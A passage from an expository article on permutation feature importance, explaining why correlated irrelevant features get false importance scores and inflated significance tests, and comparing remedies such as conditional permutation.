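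The two studies differ on which features the trees use most across all splits. Nicodemus and colleagues found that when each split had more than one candidate feature, $x_5$ and $x_6$ appeared slightly more often than the correlated features, because $x_1$ to $x_4$ compete with one another for the same places in a tree. They attribute the difference between the studies to tree depth, since their trees stopped splitting at 20 rows. How often a forest uses a feature is therefore a poor guide to the feature's permutation importance, which also depends on how near the top of the trees its splits are.

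A null feature gets false importance only when it can stand in for a feature that has a real effect. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all the coefficients to zero, a small inflation remained for correlated features, but it hardly changed with the subset size. In conditional inference forests, the inflation was even smaller, below 0.001.

Bagging, which lets every split consider all the features, removes the forced substitution but not the extrapolation. Strobl and colleagues used it to predict whether each of 310 short protein sequences binds to a target molecule, based on 104 features. Two features that correlated with influential ones ranked 8th and 9th by ordinary permutation importance, ahead of a third feature, in 11th place, that correlated only with unimportant ones. When the researchers shuffled conditionally on correlated features, the third feature moved up to 7th, ahead of both.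 The true ranking is unknown for these real data, but the change shows that ordinary shuffling can favour features correlated with influential ones even when every feature is available at every split.

Bagging may also reduce accuracy. The feature subsampling in random forests makes the trees less alike, which lowers the variance of their average but usually increases the bias. In simulations, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025, *When do Random Forests work?*) found that bagging tended to predict better than random forests when the table contained many irrelevant features, but random forests tended to predict better when the features were correlated, even when the table also contained irrelevant features.

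*Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about uninformative features in general. Subsampling lets trees split on them earlier, which makes the trees less similar at every depth. In some of the paper's simulations, this reduced both bias and variance.

An analyst who chooses the subset size by predictive accuracy may choose one that gives correlated null features more influence, because the splits that make their scores misleading also improve predictions on ordinary rows. Strobl and colleagues expected smaller subsets to predict better in their own setting, and recommended trying several sizes when features are correlated. They also found that the scores varied more between datasets when the subsets were large, so a larger subset reduces the bias but makes the rankings less stable.

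## How often do significance tests flag irrelevant features?

A null feature can rank far below the real causes and still pass a significance test, because the test compares its score only with zero. How often this happens depends on the model, the correlations and how the analyst splits the data.

### Turning a score into a p-value

PermFIT, the test that Mi and colleagues proposed, starts from the rise in squared error that the shuffle causes in each test row. Call it $d_i$ for row $i$. The score is the average of these rises, $\bar{d}$, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance fluctuation, comes from their spread:

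$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{test}}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{test}}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}, \qquad Z = \frac{\bar{d}}{SE}, \qquad p = 1 - \Phi(Z)$$

Here $\Phi(Z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $Z$. The test is one-sided, so only scores above zero count as evidence, and a feature passes at the 5% level when $Z$ exceeds 1.645. (Mi and colleagues print the variance without the division by $n_{test}$ that an earlier step in their paper includes.)

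The p-value is correct if $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution whenever the feature is null, which requires the score to be centred on zero. When features are correlated, the score is centred on the bias left over from training. In the running example, where the model is $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, the score for $x_2$ settles at 0.016. With many shuffles, the average $Z$ is 0.8 for 100 test rows ($p = 0.21$), 2.5 for 1,000 ($p = 0.006$) and 8 for 10,000 ($p < 10^{-15}$).

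Chamma and colleagues checked both parts of the assumption in a simulation with 1,000 rows and 50 features. A histogram of a null feature's PermFIT scores had the bell shape of a normal distribution. But the p-values, which should spread evenly between 0 and 1 for null features, did not. Since the shape was right, the error is more likely in where the distribution is centered.

### The error rate for least squares

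The type-I error rate is an average over training sets as well as test sets, because each training set gives the null feature a different weight. For a correctly specified linear regression, the earlier results are enough to calculate this rate.

With many shuffles, dividing the score by its standard error cancels the size of the fitted weight, as before, and leaves only its sign:

$$Z \approx \mathrm{sign}(\hat{w}_j)\left(\frac{m\sqrt{n_{test}}}{\sigma} + \text{test noise}\right)$$

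Here $m$ is again the covariance of $x_j$ with the part of the outcome that the other weights miss. Across training sets it has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{train}} \cdot \frac{R_j^2}{1 - R_j^2}$ and correlation $R_j$ with $\hat{w}_j$. Splitting it into a part that moves with $\hat{w}_j$ and a part that does not gives

$$Z \approx \sqrt{r}\left(\frac{R_j^2}{\sqrt{1 - R_j^2}}\,|G_1| + R_j\,G_2\right) + G_3, \qquad r = \frac{n_{test}}{n_{train}}$$

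where $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ are independent standard normal variables. $G_1$ is the fitted weight in units of its own standard deviation, $G_2$ is the rest of $m$, and $G_3$ is the test noise.

In a valid test, $Z$ would contain only the $G_3$ term. The $|G_1|$ term is never negative, so it pushes $Z$ upward. The $G_2$ term is equally likely to be positive or negative, but it widens the spread of $Z$, which also pushes more values above 1.645.

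Integrating over the three variables gives the share of null features that a one-sided 5% test flags:

| $R_j$ | 80% training, 20% test ($r = 1/4$) | Half and half ($r = 1$) | 20% training, 80% test ($r = 4$) | Fixed training set, unlimited test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 11% | 21% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 35% | 59% | 75% | 90% |

For correlated features, the last column is simply the share of training sets with a positive bias.

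Averaging over more shuffles makes the test more sensitive but also raises its false positive rate. With a single shuffle, as in PermFIT's formula, the shuffled column adds as much noise as the original one, which has the same effect as halving $r$. At $R_j = 0.8$ and an 80/20 split, the false positive rate is then about 10% instead of 14%.

### PermFIT in simulations

Mi and colleagues tested PermFIT on 100 normally distributed features in ten blocks of ten, where features in the same block have a correlation of $\rho$. One feature from each of the first five blocks affects the outcome, and two of those five act only through their product. That leaves 45 null features that share a block with a cause and 50 that do not. They trained on 80% of the rows, scored on the rest, and repeated each simulation 100 times.

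Without correlation, PermFIT flagged about 5% of the null features, whichever model it used. At $\rho = 0.8$ it flagged the following shares of the 45 null features that correlate with a cause:

| Rows | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |
| 1,000 | 18.8% | 31.6% | 27.7% |
| 5,000 | 20.7% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The neural network behaves much like least squares. In a block of ten features with $\rho = 0.8$, $R_j$ is 0.88, and the formula gives an error rate of 14% with one shuffle and 20% with many, regardless of the number of rows. The outcome here is not linear, so the close match may be partly luck.

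For the forest and the support vector machine, more data made false positives much more common, even though the split stayed at 80/20. The ratio of bias to standard error is roughly the model's error in the relevant direction times $\sqrt{n_{test}}$. For least squares, that error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_{train}}$, so the ratio stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. If a method learns more slowly, its bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error, and false positives become more common with more data.

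The models also differ on the 50 null features in blocks without a cause. At $\rho = 0.8$ and 5,000 rows, PermFIT flagged 9.2% of them with the neural network, 34.8% with the support vector machine, and 3.3% with the forest. In a linear regression, null features would have the same error rate whether or not their block contained a cause. The forest's low rate is consistent with its false scores coming from substitution, since these features have no cause to stand in for.

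Mi and colleagues say in their abstract that PermFIT gives valid statistical inference, but their own figures support this only for weak correlation. PermFIT did improve on an older test, which divides a forest's built-in score by its standard error. The older test flagged 88% of the correlated null features with 1,000 rows and all of them with 5,000. *A deep learning feature importance test framework for integrating informative high-dimensional biomarkers*, published in 2025, builds on PermFIT and takes a score of zero to mean that a feature contributes nothing conditional on the others. That is true of the score a perfect model would give.

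Chamma and colleagues compared PermFIT with conditional permutation, which shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. They used the same kind of neural network for both tests and ran every simulation 100 times.

Their first experiment reused the 100-feature design with 300 rows and correlations of up to 0.8. PermFIT's type-I error rate rose above the 5% target as the correlation grew, while conditional permutation's stayed at the target. The two methods ranked the features almost equally well, so the problem was limited to the p-values. Their version of PermFIT also split the data in half and scored each half, which should produce more false positives than an 80/20 split, based on the table for least squares.

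The second experiment fixed $\rho$ at 0.8, used 50 features, 20 of them with real effects, and varied the number of rows from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. The researchers generated the outcome in five ways:

- a yes-or-no outcome that depends on a weighted sum of features
- the weighted sum itself plus noise
- the same, with negative values set to zero
- products of pairs of features only
- the weighted sum and the products together

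Only conditional permutation kept the error rate at 5% in all five. In a separate run with 10,000 rows and the same correlation, PermFIT still failed.

A third experiment compared nine methods at 1,000 rows. Four did not reliably control the error rate: PermFIT, a separate regression on each feature, a fast approximation to leave-one-out refitting, and the conditional importance for forests that Strobl and colleagues had designed to solve this problem. The other five methods controlled it, but three of them, including leave-one-out refitting, detected few of the real effects.

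PermFIT did keep its false positive rate at or below 5% in the simulation that combined real UK Biobank features, which have low correlations, with an artificial outcome. Conditional permutation did too, and it detected more of the features that affected the outcome.

### Why corrections for multiple testing do not help

Mi and colleagues' simulation also shows how the errors add up in a list of discoveries. It contains 95 null features and five real causes. With 5,000 rows the tests found practically all five causes, and the false positives were as follows:

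| Model and correlation | Null features flagged | Causes flagged | Share of discoveries that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, $\rho = 0$ | 4.6 | 5 | about 48% |
| Neural network, $\rho = 0.8$ | 13.9 | 5 | about 74% |
| Random forest, $\rho = 0.8$ | 35.5 | 5 | about 88% |

Even with the valid test in the top row, half the flagged features are false positives, because real causes are so rare. Standard remedies include the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of features, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which chooses a cutoff by comparing the number of p-values below it with the number expected from null features by chance.

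Both remedies assume that the p-values are valid, so that a null feature gets a p-value below 0.001, for example, at most once in a thousand tests on average. A biased score violates this assumption most severely at small p-values. In the running example, the Bonferroni threshold for 100 features is 0.0005, or a $Z$ of 3.29. The average $Z$ of $x_2$ exceeds this at about 1,700 test rows. Correcting for a million features only raises the number of rows needed to about 4,400.

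When the test set is small, a stricter threshold removes some false positives, but it also removes weak real effects. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the small p-values of false positives also loosen the cutoff for every other feature, because the cutoff rises with the number of discoveries.

### Shuffling the outcome

An analyst can also avoid comparing the score with zero, and instead find out what scores null features get. Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, proposed a way to do this:

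1. Fit the model and compute the importance scores.
2. Shuffle the outcome column, which cuts every feature's link to it but keeps the correlations among the features.
3. Fit a new model to the shuffled data and compute the scores again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 50 to 100 when fitting a bell curve to the results.
5. The p-value is the share of these scores that exceed the original one, or the corresponding share under the fitted curve.

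They designed this test mainly to correct a different fault, forests' tendency to favour features with many categories. In their simulations, uninformative features did not get significant p-values.

For a linear regression, this test should work even for correlated null features, because the noise in the weights that causes the false score is also present after shuffling the outcome. In fact, the test is too cautious, because shuffling turns all of the outcome's variation into noise. In the running example, this raises the noise variance from 1 to 2. A null feature's score is proportional to that variance, so the comparison scores are about twice as large as they should be.

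A random forest gives the opposite result, because a null feature gets most of its false score when the trees use it in place of a correlated feature that affects the outcome. Shuffling the outcome removes every real effect, so the comparison scores contain only the slight inflation that Nicodemus and colleagues found when no feature has an effect. The test's threshold is therefore too low for a null feature correlated with features that affect the outcome.

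In *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017) call the hypothesis behind such tests the complete null, meaning that no feature is related to the outcome. Rejecting it for one feature does not show that the feature adds information beyond the others. This distinction is easy to miss in applied work. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data*, a study on detecting hepatitis C in blood serum, uses a modified version of the test and states its null hypothesis as no relation between the features and the outcome. Spectra are a difficult case for the test because absorption at neighbouring wavelengths is usually highly correlated.

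### Using negative scores as a yardstick

Refitting a forest hundreds of times is slow when the table has thousands of genes. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, avoid this by estimating the null distribution from the importance scores themselves. They split the rows into halves, train a forest on each half, and compute its importance scores on the other. A feature with a negative score is probably useless, so they use the negative scores as the lower half of the null distribution and mirror them around zero to get the upper half. Each feature's p-value is the share of this distribution above its score.

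The method needs many useless features, and it assumes that their scores are as likely to be above zero as below. The researchers checked this on five cancer datasets with 2,000 to 7,129 genes and 60 to 102 patients each, replacing the real outcomes with artificial ones:

| Study | Real effects | Correlated features | Features with zero coefficients flagged at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | no | yes | about 5% |
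| II | yes | yes | often far more than 5% |
| III | yes | no | about 5% |

Only Study II combines the two conditions that create false positives, and there the test failed to control the error rate. Janitza and colleagues do not count this as a failure because they define a relevant feature as one whose shuffling makes the trees predict worse, which includes features that merely correlate with a cause. They therefore use only Studies I and III to judge the error rate. By the conditional definition, the features flagged in Study II are false positives. Mirroring can't correct for them, since substitution raises their scores while the negative scores come mostly from features that aren't correlated with an influential one.

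Degenhardt and colleagues had the same difficulty in one of their simulations, where every feature correlated strongly with at least one other. They did not evaluate false positives there, because each selected feature was either a cause or correlated with a cause.

A third approach, the Boruta algorithm, trains the forest with a shuffled copy of every feature added to the data, then keeps the features that repeatedly score higher than the best copy. The copies are unrelated to the outcome, the original features and each other, so they cannot show how a correlated feature with no effect would score.

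In *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data*, Li, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 10,000 rows with 50 features, ten of which affected the outcome. With independent features, a version of Boruta based on permutation importance picked exactly those ten. The researchers then replaced five of the irrelevant features, each with a weighted sum of four others, including at least one real cause, plus a little noise. The permutation version again found all ten causes, but it also picked two of the sums and another irrelevant feature.

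Feature 47 is a false positive even though it is independent of the outcome and of all the real causes. Its only connection to them is that it is one of the four ingredients of feature 5. The trees probably use feature 5 as a stand-in for the two causes it contains, and feature 47 then helps them subtract the part of feature 5 that is unrelated to those causes. One false positive can apparently create another, even in a feature that does not correlate with any cause.

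### Two real datasets

*Pitfalls of Permutation Feature Importance (PFI) on the California Housing Dataset*, an example in the documentation of the Python library HiDimStat, adds a null feature to real data. The original data has eight features, such as median income and location, which the example uses to predict house values in 6,879 Californian districts. The ninth feature is the sum of three of these plus random noise. The noise has half the standard deviation of the sum, so the other features explain 80% of the ninth feature's variance ($R_j = 0.89$). By construction, the ninth feature gives no information about house values beyond what the other eight give.

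The example splits the rows into five parts and trains a neural network five times, leaving out a different part each time. The networks explain about 76% of the variance in the left-out rows. Each feature gets a score from each network on those rows, averaged over 50 shuffles, and a one-sided t-test checks whether the mean of its five scores is above zero. The test flags the made-up feature as significant at the 5% level. Conditional permutation on the same five networks does not flag it.

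The t-test also has a weakness, because it estimates chance variation from the differences among the five scores as though the networks were independent. Any two networks share three quarters of their training rows, so they probably share much of their error too. A bias common to all five makes the scores agree, and that agreement lowers the p-value even if the feature is irrelevant.

In Chamma and colleagues' other real-data analysis, nobody knows which features are truly relevant. They predicted the ages, cognitive abilities, moods and habits of the 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers from brain scans and social variables. PermFIT and conditional permutation mostly agreed, particularly on the social variables. They disagreed most over age, where conditional permutation did not flag 16 of the 66 brain measures that PermFIT had flagged. Chamma and colleagues consider these 16 spurious findings caused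 by correlations among the brain measures.

If they are right, about a quarter of PermFIT's brain discoveries for age were false. But PermFIT showed no excess of false positives in their own simulation on the same volunteers' data, which gives some reason for doubt. Both results could be right if the brain measures that predict age are much more strongly correlated than the average pair of features, but the paper does not report correlations for those 16 measures.

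The rejected measures may also contain information about age that other measures in the table duplicate. For such cases, Chamma and colleagues suggest testing features in groups, such as whole brain regions.

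## Is the score an error, or the right answer to another question?

Chamma and colleagues consider 16 of the brain measures that PermFIT identified as important to be spurious, but the neural network did use them to predict age. PermFIT's scores are therefore correct about what the network depends on, but they may be wrong about which measures carry their own information about age.

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) calls the two questions population importance and algorithmic importance. Population importance concerns the process that generates the data, for example how much the average outcome depends on age. Algorithmic importance concerns one fitted model. Permutation importance is computed from a fitted model, but many analysts read it as population importance.

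### The defence: the score describes the model

Fisher and colleagues use the word "reliance" instead of "importance" because they study how much a prediction model needs a feature to be accurate. In the running example, the reliance of $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ on $x_2$ is 1.016 as a ratio and 0.016 as a difference. On this view the score is correct, because the model gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.1 and permuting that column raises the model's error by 0.016.

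Fisher and colleagues suggest using permutation importance to find the features that need precise measurement and to work out when a model might fail. Suppose a hospital uses a model that takes the weight patients report, and a software fault attaches those weights to the wrong patients. The model will then receive rows like the shuffled ones, so the permutation score estimates how much its error will increase. The hospital can use this estimate even though reported weight is a null feature.

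Another use is auditing. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect its formula, but they had its scores and criminal records from Broward County. They computed the range of reliance on race and sex among flexible models that predicted the scores well, and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on such features as much as COMPAS does. An auditor wants to know whether the system uses race, which is a separate question from whether race is a null feature for reoffending.

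The same method separates the two features well in the running example. Among all linear models whose excess error is at most 0.004, the score of $x_2$ ranges from about −0.002 to 0.016, and the score of $x_1$ from 1.66 to 2.38. Every model this accurate relies heavily on $x_1$. Some also rely slightly on $x_2$, but a model can reach this accuracy without using it.

Fisher and colleagues also explain that retraining without the feature is no substitute for permuting it, because retraining compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. Without $x_2$, least squares would give $x_1$ a weight near 1 and predict just as well, but someone who has already deployed $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ would still have a model that relies on $x_2$.

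### What the defence leaves out

The score depends on the correlation between the features as well as on the model. With the same weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.016 when the features correlate at 0.8, zero when they are uncorrelated and −0.016 when they correlate at −0.8. *Variable Importance Clouds* presents this as a strength, because model reliance captures correlations among features, which coefficients miss. But the model uses $x_2$ in the same way in all three cases. A measure based only on how far the shuffle moves the predictions, without reference to the outcome, would give 0.020 each time, which is arguably closer to what "reliance" suggests.

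Negative scores, which correspond to ratios below 1, are also awkward. Fisher and colleagues find such ratios harder to interpret and note that a better model with a ratio of exactly 1 often exists. In the running example, $1.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$ has a negative score for $x_2$, and dropping the second term cuts its excess error from 0.036 to 0.010. The model does use $x_2$, and the negative score reflects that this use increases its error.

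The score's most serious limit is that it mixes the model's behaviour on realistic rows with its behaviour on rows that hardly ever occur. In the running example, the gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceeds 1.9 in about 1 in 370 ordinary rows. After the shuffle, it exceeds 1.9 in 18% of rows, and these rows account for 61% of the excess error of 0.020. If the hospital's software never mixes up patients, most of the score comes from kinds of rows that the model will rarely receive.

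Cynthia Rudin helped define model reliance, but she later co-wrote *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, in which she and her colleagues call such measures flawed because they make the model extrapolate. Their examples of impossible rows include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model's error on such rows is a fact about the model, but few people who ask for a feature's importance want to know it.

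The documentation paper for *xplainfi* describes all scores of this type as measures of reliance under a particular intervention, not general measures of statistical dependence. Few published importance charts have captions that explain this. In the running example, the score means that the model's error rises by 0.016 when $x_2$ loses its connection to everything else.

### The opposing view: the score should describe the world

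Scientists usually fit a model to learn about something other than the model itself. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat it as a surrogate for the process that generates the data. They want analysts to define a theoretical importance that depends only on the data distribution $P$, then estimate it, and then provide statistical guarantees. The fitted model is used only for estimation, so its errors affect the estimate of importance but not its definition.

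They ask just one thing of the theoretical importance $\psi(j, P)$, which they call the minimal axiom:

$$\psi(j, P) = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

The right-hand side is the conditional null. The axiom does not fix the size of any positive score, so analysts can choose a measure that suits their aim.

Permutation importance satisfies the axiom if the analyst computes it from the true regression function $m$. For squared error, and an outcome equal to $m(X)$ plus independent noise, the theoretical score is

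$$E\left[(m(X) - m(X^{\pi}))^2\right]$$

where $X^{\pi}$ is the shuffled row. This is zero for a null feature, which $m$ ignores. If the feature is not null, $m$ takes different values as $x_j$ varies and the other features stay fixed. The shuffle draws a fresh value at random, which will sometimes be one where $m$ differs, so the score is positive.

The argument depends on drawing the replacement values at random. If $m(x) = x(1 - x)$ and the analyst replaces $x$ with $1 - x$ in every row, no prediction changes, even though the feature determines the outcome.

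The fitted model has no such guarantee. In the running example, $\psi$ is 0 for $x_2$ and the estimate is 0.016, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues would call the score an estimation error. They say explicitly that the axiom applies only to the theoretical quantity, not to estimates from a finite sample. A measure can therefore satisfy the axiom and still produce false positives in every dataset an analyst is likely to have.

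### Should correlation change a feature's importance?

Verdinelli and Wasserman have a different complaint, which concerns features that matter. Leave-one-out refitting gives a feature with true weight $w_j$ in a linear model an importance of

$$w_j^2 \cdot E\left[(X_j - E[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\right]$$

The right-hand factor is the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. It is 0.36 for $x_1$ in the running example and would be 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99, although $x_1$ is the only cause in both cases. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. They accept that the small value is technically correct, since the model can predict almost as well without $x_1$, but they expect users to conclude wrongly that the outcome hardly depends on it.

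They propose three axioms of their own. First, importance should be zero exactly when $m$ does not depend on the feature. Second, importance should depend on how the outcome depends on the features, on the distribution of $X_j$ and on the joint distribution of the other features, but not on how $X_j$ relates to those other features (the correlation-free axiom). Third, importance should equal $w_j^2$ in a linear model, a choice they admit is debatable.

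One measure that fits is the value leave-one-out refitting would give if the feature were independent of the other features, divided by the feature's variance. In the running example, this measure is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ at any correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) introduced an earlier version in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*.

Rudin and her colleagues prove that, for squared error and a perfect model, ordinary permutation importance is exactly twice the undivided version of the decorrelated measure. Other critics object that shuffling breaks the link between the features, but the correlation-free axiom requires breaking it.

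But the real model is not perfect, and Verdinelli and Wasserman ran into the familiar problem of extrapolation when features correlate strongly. In the later paper they call removing the effect of correlation "a Faustian bargain", because it creates other kinds of bias. They recommend a slightly modified form of leave-one-out refitting, which divides the importance by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For $x_1$ this gives 0.36/0.36, or 1.

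Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether correlation distorts a score depends on the user's aim. In predicting house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area give much of the same information. An analyst who wants to know what each feature adds to the others should score both lower than the neighbourhood, which gives new information. An analyst who only wants useful predictors has no reason to lower the scores for rooms and floor area.

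This seems right, and it also shows that the dispute has little to do with false positives. When the noise is independent of the features, a function does not depend on a feature exactly when the conditional null holds, so both sets of axioms give $x_2$ a score of zero. They differ in whether they give $x_1$ a score of 0.36 or 1.

### A scale from marginal to partial

Debeer and Strobl reject the idea of one correct target. They describe a continuum with marginal importance at one end, meaning what a feature contributes by itself, and partial importance at the other, meaning what it adds to all the rest. In linear regression both ends have familiar formulas, which give these shares of the outcome's variance in the running example:

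| Perspective | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: squared correlation with the outcome | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Partial: share of variance added to the other feature | 0.18 | 0 |

Importance measures range from marginal to partial, and researchers can choose one that suits their question. In a search for disease genes, a marginal measure gives high scores to every gene associated with the disease, all of which may help predict who falls ill. A partial measure gives lower scores to genes that are only neighbours of the causal ones, which makes it more useful for understanding the biology. Debeer and Strobl place ordinary permutation importance towards the marginal end of this range.

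In the running example, the positive score for $x_2$ comes from errors in the fitted weights, so it can't be defended as a reasonable compromise between 0.32 and 0. A measure that gave any fixed weight to the marginal view would keep $x_2$ above zero however much data the analyst had. The score from least squares shrinks toward zero as the training set grows, and it is negative for one training set in five.

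The defence is more plausible for random forests trained on ordinary amounts of data, because these forests do use null features as proxies for causal ones. Debeer and Strobl, who were writing about forests, claim only that the scores describe a feature's role in the fitted forest, not in the process that generated the data.

### Which conclusions a score permits

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, by Ewald and colleagues, approaches the problem from the user's side. Imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers and a disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease, which are indispensable for the best prediction, or whether a particular set of biomarkers could replace another one. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single score can answer more than one of these questions, and work out what each method permits an analyst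 to conclude:

| Finding | Permitted conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance is not zero | The feature is associated with the outcome | The feature is independent of the others among rows with the same outcome |
| Permutation importance is zero | It is not associated with the outcome | The same, and the feature is also independent of the others overall, and the model is optimal for cross-entropy |
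| Conditional permutation importance is not zero | It adds information to the others | None |
| Leave-one-out importance is not zero | It adds information to the others | The models with and without the feature are both optimal |

(Cross-entropy is an error measure for predicted probabilities that penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The rules concern exact scores, without the noise of a finite test set.)

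The condition in the top row makes the shuffle harmless for an irrelevant feature. If the feature is independent of the outcome, and independent of the other features at each value of the outcome, then it is jointly independent of the outcome and the other features. Its score is then zero, so a nonzero score implies that the feature is associated with the outcome or the other features.

The condition rarely holds. In the running example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ still correlate at 0.69 among rows with the same outcome, so the score of 0.016 doesn't justify any conclusion, even the true one that $x_2$ is associated with $y$. Independence between features doesn't guarantee the condition either. If $y = x_1 + x_3 + \text{noise}$, with three independent terms of variance 1, the two causes correlate at −0.5 once the outcome is fixed, because a higher $x_1$ then tends to come with a lower $x_3$. Ewald and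 colleagues themselves call such assumptions typically unrealistic.

Conditional permutation importance gives a null feature an expected score of zero for any model, even a badly fitted one. If $x_2$ is null, replacing its value with one drawn from its distribution given $x_1$ leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged, so the expected error stays the same. In the running example, the score is exactly zero.

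Ewald and colleagues show that a feature can have high permutation importance without any association with the outcome. In their example, the outcome is unrelated to two identical features, and the model is $x_1 - x_2$. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to 3, so an irrelevant feature gets a score of 2.

Zero scores can also mislead. If a feature changes the spread of the outcome but not its average, the best model for squared error ignores it and every shuffling method gives it zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept this limit, on the grounds that a model of the average outcome cannot show anything more.

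### Marginal or conditional?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute Ewald and colleagues' conclusion that permutation importance suits questions about association and not conditional ones. They point out that the opposite holds for the true regression function. A null feature that correlates with a cause scores zero even though it is associated with the outcome, while either coin toss in the earlier example scores above zero with no such association. They also show that under the strict conditions for interpreting a zero score, the feature is irrelevant both marginally and conditionally, so those conditions cannot favour the marginal reading.

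Ewald and colleagues allow any model an analyst might have, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues take the function a perfect model would learn. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out the identical features in the counterexample. But nearly identical features cause almost the same problem. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.999, the model $x_1 - x_2$ has an excess error of only 0.002, and $x_1$ still scores 2.0.

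The groups also drew different lessons from the bicycle-rental data. After comparing permutation importance with leave-one-out refitting, Ewald and colleagues warned that permutation importance can give high scores to features that are related only to other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues replied that it gave the feature "year" a score of zero in their experiment. One zero does not refute the warning, which was only that such high scores can occur. "Year" may also be an unsuitable example, because the table that Ewald and colleagues used has a column counting the days since the start of 2011, which determines the year exactly. If Reyero Lobo and colleagues kept that column, "year" violates their own assumption.

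### Five verdicts on 0.016

For the model $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, the positions come out as follows:

| Position | Right value for $x_2$ | What the 0.016 is |
|---|---|---|
| Model reliance | 0.016 | A correct description of this model on shuffled rows |
| Minimal axiom | 0 | An estimation error |
| Correlation-free axiom | 0 | An estimation error |
| Marginal-to-partial scale | From 0 to 0.32 of the variance, depending on the question | Not a point on the scale |
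| Rules of Ewald and colleagues | Depends on the question | Grounds for no conclusion about the outcome |

The verdicts also differ on what counts as an improvement. Suppose the analyst retrains on ten times as many rows and the score of $x_2$ falls to 0.0016. For an auditor, both the old and new scores are correct because they describe different models, while for a scientist the new score is a better estimate of the true value, zero.

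## Which methods avoid these false positives, and at what cost?

To make null features score zero, an analyst can change how the feature is shuffled, retrain the model without the feature, or compare each feature with a synthetic copy. All three methods require more fitting than ordinary permutation importance and make real causes harder to detect when they are correlated with other features.

### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

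Conditional permutation importance keeps the part of a feature that the other features predict and shuffles the rest. Chamma and colleagues do this for any trained model:

1. Train a separate model to predict feature $j$ from the other features.
2. In each test row, subtract this prediction from the actual value. The difference is the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across the test rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row. The sum is the replacement value.
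5. Run the original model on the rows with the replacement values, without retraining it, and subtract the old error from the new one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

Suppose one patient weighs 80 kg and reports 82, while another weighs 60 kg and reports 59. If the separate model predicts that people report their measured weight, the residuals are +2 and −1. Swapping them gives reported weights of 79 and 62, which are still close to the measured weights. An ordinary shuffle that swapped the reported weights would have given the 80 kg patient a value of 59 and the 60 kg patient a value of 82.

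In the running example, the best prediction of $x_2$ from $x_1$ is $0.8x_1$, and the residual is $0.6e$. Conditional shuffling replaces $x_2$ with $0.8x_1 + 0.6e'$, where $e'$ comes from another row. Apart from the noise, the error of the model $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is $0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$, or $0.02x_1 - 0.06e$, which has an average square of 0.004. After the conditional shuffle, the error is $0.02x_1 - 0.06e'$, which has the same average square. The score of $x_2$ therefore settles at 0, compared with 0.016 under ordinary shuffling.

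The errors in the weights don't affect this result. The old bias came from the product of the change in $x_2$ and the part of the outcome that the weight on $x_1$ misses. Here $x_2$ changes by $0.6(e - e')$, which is unrelated to $x_1$, so the product averages to zero for any weights. The real cause $x_1$ still has a positive score, but it falls from 1.66 to 0.65 because $x_2$ predicts 64% of the variance of $x_1$ and only the other 36% gets shuffled.

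The separate model does not use the outcome, so it can also learn from rows where the outcome is missing, such as patients who haven't been tested for the disease.

### The earlier version for forests

In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed shuffling within groups of similar rows, using groups taken from the forest itself. As Debeer and Strobl describe the algorithm, it first picks the features that are associated with feature $j$. For each tree, it collects every threshold at which the tree splits on those features and extends the thresholds into a grid over the whole feature space. It then shuffles feature $j$ among the left-out rows in each cell and averages the rise in error over the trees.

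How well this works depends on how fine the grid is. If the grid for $x_2$ has a single split at $x_1 = 0$, the shuffled $x_2$ still correlates with $x_1$ at 0.51, and the score falls from 0.016 to 0.006. With four cells that have equal numbers of rows, the score falls to 0.002. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that a fine grid over many features leaves too few rows in each cell to shuffle, while a coarse grid still makes the model extrapolate.

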